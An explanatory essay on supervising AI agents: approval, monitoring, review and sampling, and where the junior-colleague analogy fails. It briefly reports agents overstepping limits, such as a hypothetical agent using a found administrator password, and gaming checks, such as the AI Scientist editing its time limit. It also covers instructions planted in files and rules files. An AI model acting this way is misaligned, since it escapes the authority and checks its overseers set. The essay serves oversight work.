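# Supervising AI Agents: Junior-Colleague Review Compared with Approval, Monitoring, Automated Checks and Sampling

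## AI agents and the ways of supervising them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions with tools, such as running commands or editing files, to reach a goal a person has set. It works in a loop, acting, observing the result and adjusting its plan until it finishes or needs a person's input, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent asked to submit receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and files it in the employer's expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again.

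The person who delegates work to an AI agent is its supervisor and must answer for what it does. Common advice is to review an agent's work as one would a junior colleague's. Supervisors can also approve actions one by one, watch the agent as it runs, have tests or other AI systems check the results, or read only a sample. How well each method works depends on how the agent gets from a goal to a result and what can go wrong along the way. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where people use agents most, and it may not apply to other kinds of work.

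### From goal to result

Anthropic breaks an agent into four parts. The model does the reasoning. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails the model runs under. Tools let the model act on email, files or a command line, and the environment determines which systems and data it can reach. A supervisor can restrict any of the four, and a careless choice in one can undo the precautions taken in the others.

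Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, illustrates the loop with a typical request. An agent told to fix a project's failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The user specifies none of these steps. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, that agents differ from older automation because people hand over discretion, meaning the choice of procedure, along with the action itself. They use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the space between what a user asks for and what the agent does.

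Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, which a developer can change without disturbing the main version. In Git, the program many projects use to keep their history, a branch can exist both on the developer's own machine and on a server shared with colleagues. Git's documentation page *Remote Branches* explains that the copies do not synchronise automatically and that deleting the shared one takes its own command. The agent listed the shared branches, built a pattern to match their names, and issued a command to delete those that matched. The user may have wanted to delete only the local copies.

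If so, the agent misread the goal, and flawless work afterwards could not have helped. But an agent that understands the goal can still fail at the same request in other ways, such as by making a wrong assumption. Each developer's machine keeps bookmarks that record where the shared branches stood when it last contacted the server. An agent that judged a branch's age by these bookmarks alone could take it for abandoned when a colleague had updated it that morning. Anthropic counts errors of this sort as honest mistakes, and its examples include an agent treating a branch as its own when it belongs to someone else.

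It is harder to spot when an agent oversteps its authority. Suppose the server refuses the deletion, and the agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and uses it. The agent has the right goal and the right facts, but nobody gave it permission to do this. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and finds it tricky to catch because the action looks like reasonable problem-solving. Passi and Singh cite a case from Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", a system for automating research. When experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

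An agent can also make a mistake in carrying out a task, such as using a name pattern meant for last year's bug fixes that also matches the branch holding next week's release. Anthropic lists two further causes of dangerous actions, neither of which is needed for the branch mistake to happen: instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, and a model pursuing a goal of its own.

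Anthropic describes the deletion as irreversible. According to Git's documentation, however, the command removes a pointer, the server generally keeps the underlying data until its next clean-up, and recovery is often easy. The extent of the damage therefore depends a good deal on how soon somebody notices. Claude Code's built-in undo would not help, because it uses snapshots of files taken before editing and cannot take snapshots of remote systems.

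### Where a supervisor can act

The supervisor of the branch clean-up can prevent or limit the loss at several points. Before the work starts, adding "only on my machine" to the instruction would settle the ambiguity, and withdrawing the agent's permission to write to the server would make those words unnecessary. The supervisor can also ask for a plan and correct it. Once the agent is working, an approval prompt can hold a single action, such as the delete command, until a person allows or refuses it. A supervisor who is watching can also interrupt the run. Afterwards, someone can compare the list of branches with the earlier one.

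Developers do use these opportunities to supervise agents. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and sorted their oversight work by time into control set up in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring during the run, and review afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that this order comes partly from their interview questions, which covered oversight before, during and after a run.

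The main ways of supervising differ in which opening they use and in who does the checking:

- Reviewing finished work: a person reads what the agent produced before accepting it.
- Approving each action: the agent waits at each step, or each risky step, until a person allows or refuses it.
- Monitoring a run: a person or another AI system follows the agent's actions as they happen and can stop them.
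- Checking results automatically: software tests or AI reviewers examine the output, and a person sees only what they flag, if that.
- Checking a sample: a person examines some of the work closely and accepts the rest unread.

These methods would perform very differently on the branch clean-up. An approval prompt could save the branches if the person reads the command. Monitoring could also save them if the monitor reacts before the command finishes. Review would come after the loss, though perhaps in time to recover the data. Ordinary software tests would probably not detect the loss, because deleting side branches doesn't change the main version of the code. A sample might not include this run.

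### Speed, scale and opacity

Three difficulties recur with all of these methods. The first is speed, since the agent acts faster than a person can follow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who receive intermediate actions and outputs faster than they can meaningfully review them. Working out which branches the delete command's pattern matches, for example, takes much longer than running the command.

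The problem of scale is that agents produce more work than people can read, even if the agents wait for review. Passi and Singh describe a case in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, checking the answer to this one trivia question would take half an hour of reading, and checking twenty such runs would take ten hours. Making an agent pause before each action solves the problem of speed but not of scale, because somebody still has to read every request.

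Opacity means that the result does not show how the agent reached it. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers had an agent compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The proper method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly's track to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the true average, so the answer fell within the accepted tolerance and passed. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's procedure.

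The evidence of what the agent had done came from its trace, the record of its messages, tool calls and tool results during a run. Traces are the obvious way to make agents less opaque, but they are long, so using them makes the problem of scale worse. They also leave gaps. Passi and Singh report that users often cannot tell from the available records why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint.

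In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) name the same three difficulties and suggest that, because of them, reacting to what an agent does, either during the run or after it, may not be enough. They think limits that people set beforehand may still work, since nobody has to keep up with the agent to enforce them. They base this argument on the structure of the problem and did not test it.

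### Misses and false alarms

Any check, human or automatic, can fail in two directions, and it takes two numbers to describe it. The miss rate is the share of bad actions or results that the check lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. (Engineers usually call them the false-negative and false-positive rates.)

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which 5 are bad and 95 harmless. A reviewer flags 4 of the bad actions and, wrongly, 19 of the harmless ones. The miss rate is 1 in 5, or 20%, and the false alarm rate is 19 in 95, also 20%. Although the rates are equal, only 4 of the 23 flagged actions are bad, so whoever follows up the flags will find nothing wrong about five times in six. This happens whenever bad actions are rare, and it's one reason people stop taking warnings seriously.

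Reducing the number of missed bad actions usually increases false alarms, and vice versa. If 5 of 100 actions are bad, a strict reviewer might catch all 5 but flag 40 harmless ones, while a more lenient one might flag only 2 harmless actions but miss 3 bad ones. A reviewer who allows everything raises no false alarms and misses every bad action, yet is still right 95 times out of 100. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a check on agents.

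### What effective oversight requires

The same reviewer can have a low miss rate on one task and a very high one on another. Passi and Singh set out four conditions a person needs to oversee an agent effectively, and the branch clean-up illustrates each one.

Knowledge means understanding well enough what the agent can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail. A supervisor who doesn't realise that the agent can reach the shared server has no reason to worry about it. Observation means seeing and being able to interpret the agent's steps as well as its output. In this case, the supervisor needs to see the actual delete command and the branches it matches. Control means being able to direct the work, for instance by restricting tools and data or requiring confirmation for certain actions. Intervention means pausing or redirecting the agent, or reversing its actions, before errors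 compound.

Passi and Singh argue that intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. A pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Yet in the systems they observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention, and sometimes control, and neglected knowledge and observation. They think this is partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done. They also expect the problem to persist as agents improve, because supervisors become complacent when a system nearly always works. Their fieldwork, in settings like the fly laboratory, illustrates the four conditions well but does not measure how much each one matters.

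### The human in the loop

Companies and regulators often describe supervision as having a "human in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to several origins. In aviation, the human was there to prevent harm. In debates about autonomous weapons, the human was there to authorise the use of force, and in machine learning, to give feedback that a system could learn from. A user who clicks "allow" on an agent's request may be doing all three at once.

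Baum and Laux define the term more precisely by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stops, the person is in the loop and works as a gate, as with an approval prompt before the branch deletion. If the process continues unless the person steps in, the person is on the loop and works as a switch, as when a user watches the run, ready to press the interrupt key. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't cover how well the person supervises. A user who approves all 100 actions in the earlier example without reading them is in the loop by this definition, but has a miss rate of 100%. Baum and Laux do not count such rubber-stamping as oversight, and they think a well-prepared person on the loop may give better protection than an inattentive one in the loop.

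Human oversight of older automated systems has failed when people lacked the knowledge or power to intervene. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, warns that adding a person does not ensure better outcomes, and its cases fit Passi and Singh's conditions closely. Boeing gave pilots of the 737 MAX too little information and training about an automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down. They struggled to override it in emergencies that contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. In England in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group but had given it no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

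## What the junior-colleague analogy tells a supervisor to do

The advice to treat an AI system as a junior colleague dates from before most people had used an agent. The best-known version is from May 2023, when Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, published *On-boarding your AI Intern* in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He described chatbots as interns that "work infinitely fast and sometimes lie to make you happy". He advised readers to treat them like any new worker by finding out their strengths and weaknesses, giving them a role and some context, and correcting their mistakes. In a footnote he called this "a very loose analogy".

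Software developers soon had their own version of the analogy. In *How to tackle unreliability of coding assistants* (2023), Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, suggested that teams make up a persona for their coding assistant. Hers, Dusty, was eager to help, stubborn, "very well-read, but inexperienced", and unwilling to admit ignorance. A team could praise Dusty or complain about it, but should never say that Dusty caused an incident. Dusty is in effect a minor with no "license to commit" (a commit is a change recorded in a project's history), so the human developers are responsible for what is committed. The assistants of 2023 mostly completed lines of code and answered questions, but the firm's June 2025 slides, *From autocomplete to agents*, listed the same traits under the title "Our AI team mate".

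That month Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, compared agents to junior engineers in *Agentic Engineering in Action* (2025), an interview published by Zed, which makes a code editor. He said the best way he had found to coach juniors was to give them "a well-scoped problem with a lot of guardrails", and he had told his agent exactly what he would have told a junior engineer new to the project. Juniors sent off on open-ended problems were "a disaster", he said, and AI was more or less the same.

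### Before the agent starts

None of the three sets out a complete method, but combined with other practitioners' advice, their recommendations form eight steps: choosing a suitable task, writing the brief, limiting the agent's access and authority, agreeing on a plan, letting the agent work, reviewing the result, giving feedback, and widening the agent's authority as its record improves.

A small bug fix can show what each step is for. An online shop stores the time of every order in UTC, the world's reference time, and takes the invoice date from it. A customer in Auckland who orders at 9 a.m. on 5 March gets an invoice dated 4 March, because it is still 8 p.m. the day before in UTC. The supervisor wants an agent to fix this.

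The supervisor first has to decide whether an agent should do the job. Mollick sorted work into four classes. People keep "Just Me" tasks for themselves, hand over "Delegated" tasks and review the result, pass "Centaur" tasks back and forth with the AI, and leave "Automated" tasks to the AI without checking the result. He expected the last class to be very small for now. A stricter rule, from a guide on Zed's blog, is to use agents only for tasks you already know how to do. Both are meant to keep supervisors from receiving work they cannot judge.

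Learning where agents fail takes practice. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Hashimoto (2026) describes doing his work twice, once by hand and once by pushing an agent to match the quality of his result without seeing it. He found this excruciating, but it taught him when not to use an agent. The invoice job looks suitable because the supervisor understands the fault and can easily work out the right dates.

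A poor brief for it would be "Some customers are getting the wrong date on their invoices. Please fix it." An agent could comply by adding 13 hours to every order time, which corrects Auckland's invoices and spoils London's. It could also rewrite invoices that customers have already filed with their tax returns. Hashimoto expects much the same of a request that only names the bug: the agent would probably fix it, but so crudely that the code would be hard to maintain. He prefers to give the goal along with the shape of the solution. A better brief might read:

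> Invoices show the order date in UTC. They should use the time zone in the customer's profile. Make the change in the function that formats invoices. Keep storing order times in UTC, and don't change invoices we have already sent. The job is done when an Auckland order placed at 9 a.m. on 5 March prints 5 March, a London order placed at 3 p.m. on 5 March still prints 5 March, and all existing tests pass. If a profile has no time zone, stop and ask me.

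Acceptance criteria are statements about the finished work that somebody can check to decide whether the job is done. They are more useful when chosen to catch likely wrong answers. The London order is there to catch the 13-hour shortcut, and it has to be an afternoon order because adding 13 hours to 9 a.m. in London would leave the date unchanged.

Poor briefs are common outside software too. In *We Interviewed A.I. Agents. They Nailed Your Co-Workers' Worst Habits*, Ferrazzi (2026) admits he asked his agent to "summarize the latest client coaching conversation and flag follow-ups". But there were three recorded conversations, two versions of the notes, and an email thread that mentioned the client's most important problem. The agent's answer looked right at first.

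People who know what a brief should include do not always include it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with professional developers about security, followed by observation of 14 of them doing coding tasks with an AI assistant. None mentioned security in the first prompt, even those who had just explained the relevant dangers. Developers who thought of the AI as a junior engineer did not consistently brief it like one. The group was small, and developers may take more care at work, because none of the code they wrote in the study would go into use.

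A written brief is also useful at the end, because the reviewer can check the result against it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* that 14 of 32 practitioners who reviewed code with an AI label and the prompt behind it used the prompt, either as a requirement or as background.

Juniors pick up much in their first weeks that an agent would need to be told in every brief, so developers put it in a standing instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of a session. The file might contain the command that runs the tests, the project's naming rules and a list of files to leave alone. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) reports that developers ask largely the same things of agents in such files as they expect of juniors, except that they also expect juniors to drive their own growth.

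It is less clear how well the files work. Hashimoto writes that every line in Ghostty's file responds to something an agent once did badly, and that the file almost completely stopped those mistakes. But in *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), Böckeler reports that rules reduce missteps but don't eliminate them, and that agents follow them less reliably the longer a session lasts. Models improved in the year between the two accounts, but the kind of rule probably matters too. Hashimoto's examples are things like which command to run, while Böckeler wanted agents to avoid writing redundant tests, which takes judgement.

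According to DevClass's *Encourage the AI coding skeptics, curb the enthusiasts*, she has also warned that the rule "follow best practices" may not work, since nobody knows what the model treats as best practice. She also said that rules files shared on the internet can contain hidden characters that lead an agent to insert harmful code.

Because an agent can ignore a written rule, the supervisor also limits what it is able to do. For the invoice job, the agent has to edit code and run tests, but it doesn't need the shop's live database or mail system, so the supervisor can withhold permission to use them. A sandbox goes further by confining the agent to a closed environment where its actions cannot affect anything outside. For this job, the sandbox might hold a copy of the code and some invented orders. If the agent rewrote old invoices despite the brief, it would change only invented ones.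 The sandbox does not improve the code, which can still be wrong after it leaves.

Some of the developers Bappy and colleagues interviewed had set such limits on their own. One revoked his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he had not intended. Others keep a single decision for themselves. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, lets agents write code with full autonomy but always makes the commit himself, which is the rule Böckeler set for Dusty.

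The last step in preparation is for the supervisor to correct the agent's plan before it writes any code. Zed's guide recommends saving the agreed plan to a file, with the goal, the constraints and the files involved, so that later prompts can refer to it. For vague requests, Hashimoto uses one session to plan and another to carry out the plan. Planning first is meant to catch wrong assumptions while they are easy to correct. For the invoices, the agent might propose looking up each customer's time zone and adding a fixed number of hours. The supervisor can point out that Auckland is 13 hours ahead of UTC in March but only 12 in July. Both orders in the brief are from March, so the tests would not have caught the error, and the supervisor should add a late-evening order from July.

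### During and after the run

Practitioners disagree about how closely to watch an agent as it works. Zed's guide tells supervisors to stay involved, because agents tend to push on when something is unclear or to abandon a task half-finished. Warning signs include changes to unexpected files, repeated attempts at the same fix, and "TODO" comments where there should be code. Hashimoto turns off notifications, works on something else and checks on the agent at natural breaks. But he does this with tasks he is nearly certain the agent will solve, so he and Zed may disagree less than they seem to.

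They do agree on keeping tasks small. If the shop also wanted local dates in its emails and on its shipping labels, those would be separate jobs with separate tests. An error in one could then not spread far, and it would be clear which change had caused it. Tests also help the agent correct itself, as Hashimoto found that an agent that can verify its work usually fixes its own mistakes.

Review is meant to stop faulty work from reaching other people. On the invoice job, the supervisor would run the tests, read the changed function, look at a few printed invoices and check that no other file had changed. Zed's guide says a person should sign off on every line because "Your name is on the code". Crnjanski's *Treat Your AI Assistant Like an Overconfident Junior Developer* summarises a talk in which Böckeler also recommended checkpoints, so that a team can return to an earlier version if the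 reviewer misses something.

Suppose the new code works, but the agent has written its own routine for converting times when the project already had one. Böckeler lists duplicated code among the faults she often had to correct. Mollick advises treating an error as one would a person's, by pointing it out, asking for something better, and seeing whether the agent improves or needed more information. That fixes the current code, but to stop the next run from repeating the mistake, the supervisor also adds a line about the existing routine to the instruction file. Hashimoto calls this habit "harness engineering", and sometimes writes the agent a small tool instead of a rule.

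After an agent has done a number of tasks well, the supervisor can give it more authority. Hashimoto began by checking everything against his own work. Later he let agents sort incoming bug reports at the end of the day, though not reply to anyone, and after that he let them fix the easy ones in the background. Widening authority gradually protects against trusting an agent too early and against inspecting reliable work forever. It depends on past good work predicting good work on the next task, which may be less true of agents than of people. A practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) rejects this step and regards AI as an "unpredictably unreliable junior engineer" whose output needs full scrutiny "every time, forever". If that is right, the analogy loses much of its appeal, because a supervisor who reviews a junior's work closely can usually expect to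 stop doing so eventually.

### Other comparisons

A supervisor might compare an agent to something other than an intern. In *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, a commentary in Fortune, Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) describe five "mental models" that people use to think about agents. Each model changes what the supervisor specifies and checks, and each fails in a different way.

| Model | What the supervisor does | What can go wrong |
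|---|---|---|
| Tool | Orders a narrow task and evaluates the output | Too little supervision once the agent makes choices of its own |
| Intern | Gives context, inspects closely, corrects, and extends responsibility gradually | Time wasted on micromanaging work the agent already does reliably |
| Service provider | Sets the outcome, standards, limits and cases to refer back, and leaves the method open | Losing sight of how the agent does the work |
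| Teammate or peer | Works with the agent continuously, exchanging ideas and feedback | Assuming that it shares the organisation's context or responsibility |
| Expert | Asks for analysis or advice, then decides | Deferring to an answer because it sounds authoritative |

A supervisor who treats the agent as a service provider would specify the correct dates for the invoice job and forbid changes to old invoices, but would not care which function the agent changed. One who treats it as an expert might first ask whether invoices should carry the customer's date at all. Ferrazzi and Smith think an agent can move between rows. The same system may be an expert on a large dataset and an intern in an unfamiliar situation, but a person always remains accountable.

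They say the five models come from their research, but they give no sample, method or figures, and their firm coaches companies on working with AI. The list is a convenient vocabulary, but it isn't evidence of how many people think in these ways or which way works best.

Zed's guide compares an agent's code to a pull request (a proposed change submitted for review before it is merged) from an outside contributor. Such a contributor does not know the team's practices or standards, so the reviewer should be stricter than with a colleague. Like the junior-colleague analogy, this comparison calls for careful review, but it does not assume that the author will get better at the job over time. Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, compares delegating to an agent with delegation between people and with outsourcing, which is close to the service-provider model.

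A supervisor would expect a senior peer to object to a bad brief as well as carry out a good one. One developer in the study by Bappy and colleagues complained that his agent accepted whatever he told it. He wanted it to be more critical of the user's opinion. People who run several agents at once often picture them as a team. The early adopters in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025) gave agents roles such as analyst, writer or reviewer, so for them supervision begins with dividing up the work.

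### Whether the label changes the checking

Ferrazzi and Smith cite research in which people caught 18% fewer errors when they believed the work came from an "AI employee". BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives the same figure for a study of more than 1,200 managers. A draft of the underlying paper contains a much narrower result.

For that experiment, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (*Putting AI on the Org Chart*, 2026) gave managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review five documents with deliberate errors. The final analysis covered 813 people. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, but with one of three introductions. Some read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest read that the drafts came from Alex, a recent human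 hire in the same position.

Across the whole sample, the label had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The researchers scored each review from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines the share of errors the reviewer caught with the share of the reviewer's flags that were correct. The average score was 0.48 under the tool label and differed by less than 0.01 under each of the other two labels.

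The drop occurred among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23% of those surveyed. Their score was 0.44 under the tool label and about 0.07 (16%) lower under the AI-employee label. They also asked for a second review more often, even though an unnecessary request would cost them money, and assigned themselves 9 percentage points less of the responsibility. The human label produced no comparable drop. Wiles used a spreadsheet to explain the result in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. People who find an error in a spreadsheet think they made a mistake, but if they start calling it Steve, they may come to believe that Steve made the mistake. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, mentions an organisation that has an agent named Kevin and explains errors by saying "Kevin made a mistake". Böckeler's rule about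 Dusty was meant to prevent people from shifting blame to the agent in this way.

The subgroup result is plausible, because the researchers had reason to expect an effect where the label was already used at work. It's also imprecise. If the subgroup made up the same share of the final sample, it had fewer than 200 people, divided among three versions. The versions also differed in more than the label. Managers had only recently started using the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and it's reasonable to check a new tool more closely.

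In a Microsoft experiment reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 engineers review four pieces of code each. Randomly assigned labels described the author as an engineer either at the lowest level or near the top, and as either having used AI or not. Reviewers rated the same code as worse, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior had written it. The AI label had no detectable effect. Neither label changed the number of comments that reviewers left. The study was about human authors who use AI, not about agents, and the number of comments doesn't show how many bugs reviewers found. Still, thinking of an agent as a junior may lower a reviewer's opinion of the code without making the review more thorough.

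Eye-tracking measurements by Khojah and colleagues suggest the same. People had written all the code in that study, but the researchers labelled parts of it as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labelled parts for longer, up to 60% longer where the code was complex, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. None of these experiments shows that reviewers catch more of an AI system's mistakes when they think of it as a junior colleague. If the analogy helps, it more likely does so by prompting people to take certain steps before the review.

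### Mollick's second thoughts

Mollick came to doubt the intern comparison. In November 2024 he wrote that it led people to use AI "in very constrained ways" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog). He thought any recent leading model was probably much better than any intern they could hire, "but also weirder". He suggested thinking of AI as an infinitely patient new coworker who comes highly recommended, whose real abilities are unclear, and who forgets everything between conversations. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen (2024) likewise thought the intern had been a great metaphor in early 2023 but was "naïve and limiting" by late 2024. The new comparison mostly changes which tasks a supervisor delegates. A supervisor who pictures a gifted but forgetful coworker would try harder work than the chores given to an intern, and would explain the background every time.

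By September 2025, when he wrote *On Working with Wizards*, Mollick thought the coworker analogy was becoming outdated too. He had asked GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest model, to criticise the methods of an academic paper that had taken him over a year to write. In under ten minutes it produced a detailed critique that identified a small mismatch between two tables, which no reviewer had noticed. Mollick confirmed the error but could not tell how the model had found it, or whether it had really done everything else it reported. He also gave Claude a single instruction to turn a desk manufacturer's financial model into one for a cheese shop. He would have made some choices differently but found no substantive mistakes.

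The results were good, and he had taken no part in producing them. He says users are moving "from partners to audience". He could check the work because he was an expert in each subject, and he worries that every job people hand over takes away a chance to develop the judgement that checking requires. He advises people to learn when to use AI in this way, to become good judges of its output, and to give "provisional trust", which means asking whether a result is useful enough for its purpose when nobody can establish that it is entirely correct. One reader objected that the secrecy is a design choice. Claude Code shows its tool calls as it works, and this reader often interrupts it when it takes a wrong turn.

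Several of the eight steps disappear with a wizard. The user does not agree on a plan or follow the work, and can review only part of the result. However, Mollick wrote in November 2025 that Google's latest model still needed a manager to guide and check it, and in January 2026 that "managing agents is really a management problem". The skills he listed were specifying goals, providing context, dividing up tasks and giving feedback. The first three are part of the preparation, where the junior-colleague analogy is most practical. Feedback is harder, because a supervisor who cannot judge the work has little to tell the agent.

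## Where an AI agent differs from a junior colleague

Few supervisors read everything a junior colleague produces. They check the first jobs closely and later ones lightly, and the lighter checking is usually safe because of seven facts about human juniors:

- They learn from correction.
- If they can do one task, they can usually do similar ones.
- Their weak work tends to look weak.
- They can say truthfully what they did and where they have doubts.
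- The same person comes back tomorrow.
- They answer for what they do.
- They may become the next reviewer.

Some juniors don't fit this description either, because they bluff or leave after a month. Agents fit it less well, and where they lack one of the traits described, the supervisor has to find a substitute for it or keep checking closely.

### Learning from correction

A junior colleague who is corrected for putting the wrong date on an invoice will probably be careful with dates afterwards, including in other documents. An agent can also use a correction, but often only within the same conversation, because the correction does not change the underlying model. A new session starts without it unless someone, or the product's memory feature, has saved it.

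Instruction files usually replace learning, but they leave most of the work to the supervisor, who has to work out the general lesson from each mistake and delete outdated rules. An agent given a rule about invoice dates may also fail to apply it to the dates on shipping labels.

An agent could in principle keep these notes itself. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), researchers gave an agent that trains other AI models a library of short "skill" files with advice on known pitfalls. One file explained how to save new experience as further skills. The agent consulted the library an average of 18 to 60 times per run, depending on the task, but never added a file. Other agents may do better, especially if told to take notes, but a supervisor shouldn't assume an agent will add to its instructions just because it reads them.

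Juniors also understand a project better the longer they work on it. But some developers find that agents seem most expert when a project is small, and make more careless changes once the code is too large for the model to take in at once.

### What a track record predicts

A supervisor who has seen a junior fix three similar bugs will reasonably expect a decent job on the fourth. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), tested how far language models justify the same expectation. It uses 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as names or layout. Every model answered every question six times.

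The five best of the 18 models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get a whole family right four times, which requires all 16 answers to be correct. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%, so they would give at least one wrong answer in about one family in seven.

Some of that drop is expected, because 16 answers offer more chances to fail than one. More surprisingly, failures within a family were only weakly related. A model that lacked a skill should fail most of the questions in a family. Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the five, had on average a 93.8% chance of answering a given question correctly four times in a row. If its failures within a family were completely unrelated, it would get 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, of families entirely right. The actual figure was 80.5%, only slightly higher. Among the 12 best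 models, most families with any failure had failures on only one question.

A supervisor can therefore still use a long record to estimate roughly how often a model fails, but success on three similar jobs is little help in predicting whether it will fail on the fourth. A supervisor also can't easily guess which kinds of task a model will get wrong. When Kelly and colleagues ranked 19 kinds of question by difficulty, the order for models was largely the reverse of the order for people (a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be an exact reversal). People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models' accuracy was among its lowest on counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. A supervisor who checks the parts of an agent's work that people find hard and skims the easy parts, as one might with a junior, could miss the errors.

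The test is a limited guide to how agents perform at work. The researchers kept only questions that some model had already failed, so everyday failure rates should be lower. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, which matters less for writing code than for reading scanned receipts. The models also answered single questions without tools. People got about 91% of the original questions right in one attempt, a lower score than the best models achieved. Nobody tested whether people would be right 16 times in a row, so the results show that models are uneven but not that junior colleagues are steadier.

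Relying on a track record also assumes that the same worker returns, but companies can replace the model behind an agent while its users carry on as before. This happened during the study, when Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so Kelly and colleagues left the older model out of their main results. A new version is often better overall. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74% on the 16-answer measure, compared with 50% for Claude Fable 5.1. But a version with a higher average may still be worse at some tasks. Performance also depends on settings such as reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68% at its highest effort and 35% at low effort.

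The instruction file, tests and access limits can stay in place when the model changes, but the trust earned by the old model may not be justified for the new one. A supervisor can keep a few old tasks with known answers, rerun them whenever the model or its settings change, and return to close checking until there are enough new results.

### Whether poor work looks poor

An agent can produce tidy code and confident prose whether or not it has understood the job, so polish is poor evidence that its work is sound. A junior's weak work often shows in clumsy code, missing tests or an explanation that trails off, and reviewers learn to treat polish as a sign of care. Some warning signs carry over to agents, such as the "TODO" comments and repeated failed fixes that Zed's guide lists.

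In another example from the fruit fly laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent labels each frame of a video according to whether a fly's leg is on the ground or swinging. The task involves both Python, which starts counting at zero, and MATLAB, which starts at one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame, but the code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible.

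Ryo, the lead researcher, could quickly check for larger errors. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the two lines on the graph should rise and fall in turn. They would still do so after a one-frame shift, so to find that error he would need a more exact check, such as a comparison with a short clip already labelled by hand.

Small errors of this kind seem to be common. An AI judge estimated that about 40% of models' wrong answers to questions in *Humanity's First Exam* were off by one or had a single wrong element. A second AI judge put the share at 32%.

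A reviewer can ask a junior colleague which parts of the work were guesses and read those first. An agent will also answer that question, but it generates the answer anew, and the answer may not match what happened during the run. Passi and Singh consider such explanations a poor and possibly harmful substitute for reliable records, because they can be coherent but wrong. The reasoning text that a model writes as it works isn't fully reliable either.

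Unprompted expressions of doubt are not much more help. When Anthropic's models failed a question in the exam, they expressed doubt or offered an alternative 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not count how often models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether doubt is a useful warning. Most wrong answers came without any expression of doubt, so its absence is no reassurance. An agent's summary can still help a reviewer decide where to look, but the evidence has to come from the trace, the changed files and the test results.

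### Who answers for the work

A junior colleague who hands in false work may have to explain it and may lose the job, which is a reason to take care. An agent has no salary, licence or reputation of its own to lose, so responsibility has to rest with people. The legal profession has spelled out this responsibility more fully than most, because its rules already covered the supervision of junior lawyers and assistants.

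In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of US lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion is guidance, and each state's own rules bind the lawyers there. Vaquill, a legal software company, explains in its guide *ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024)* how the opinion applies existing duties of supervision to AI. A firm's managers must set clear policies on which uses of AI they permit. Supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers and other staff under them meet their professional obligations when using AI, and must see that they are trained. Firms also have supervisory duties towards outside companies that provide AI tools.

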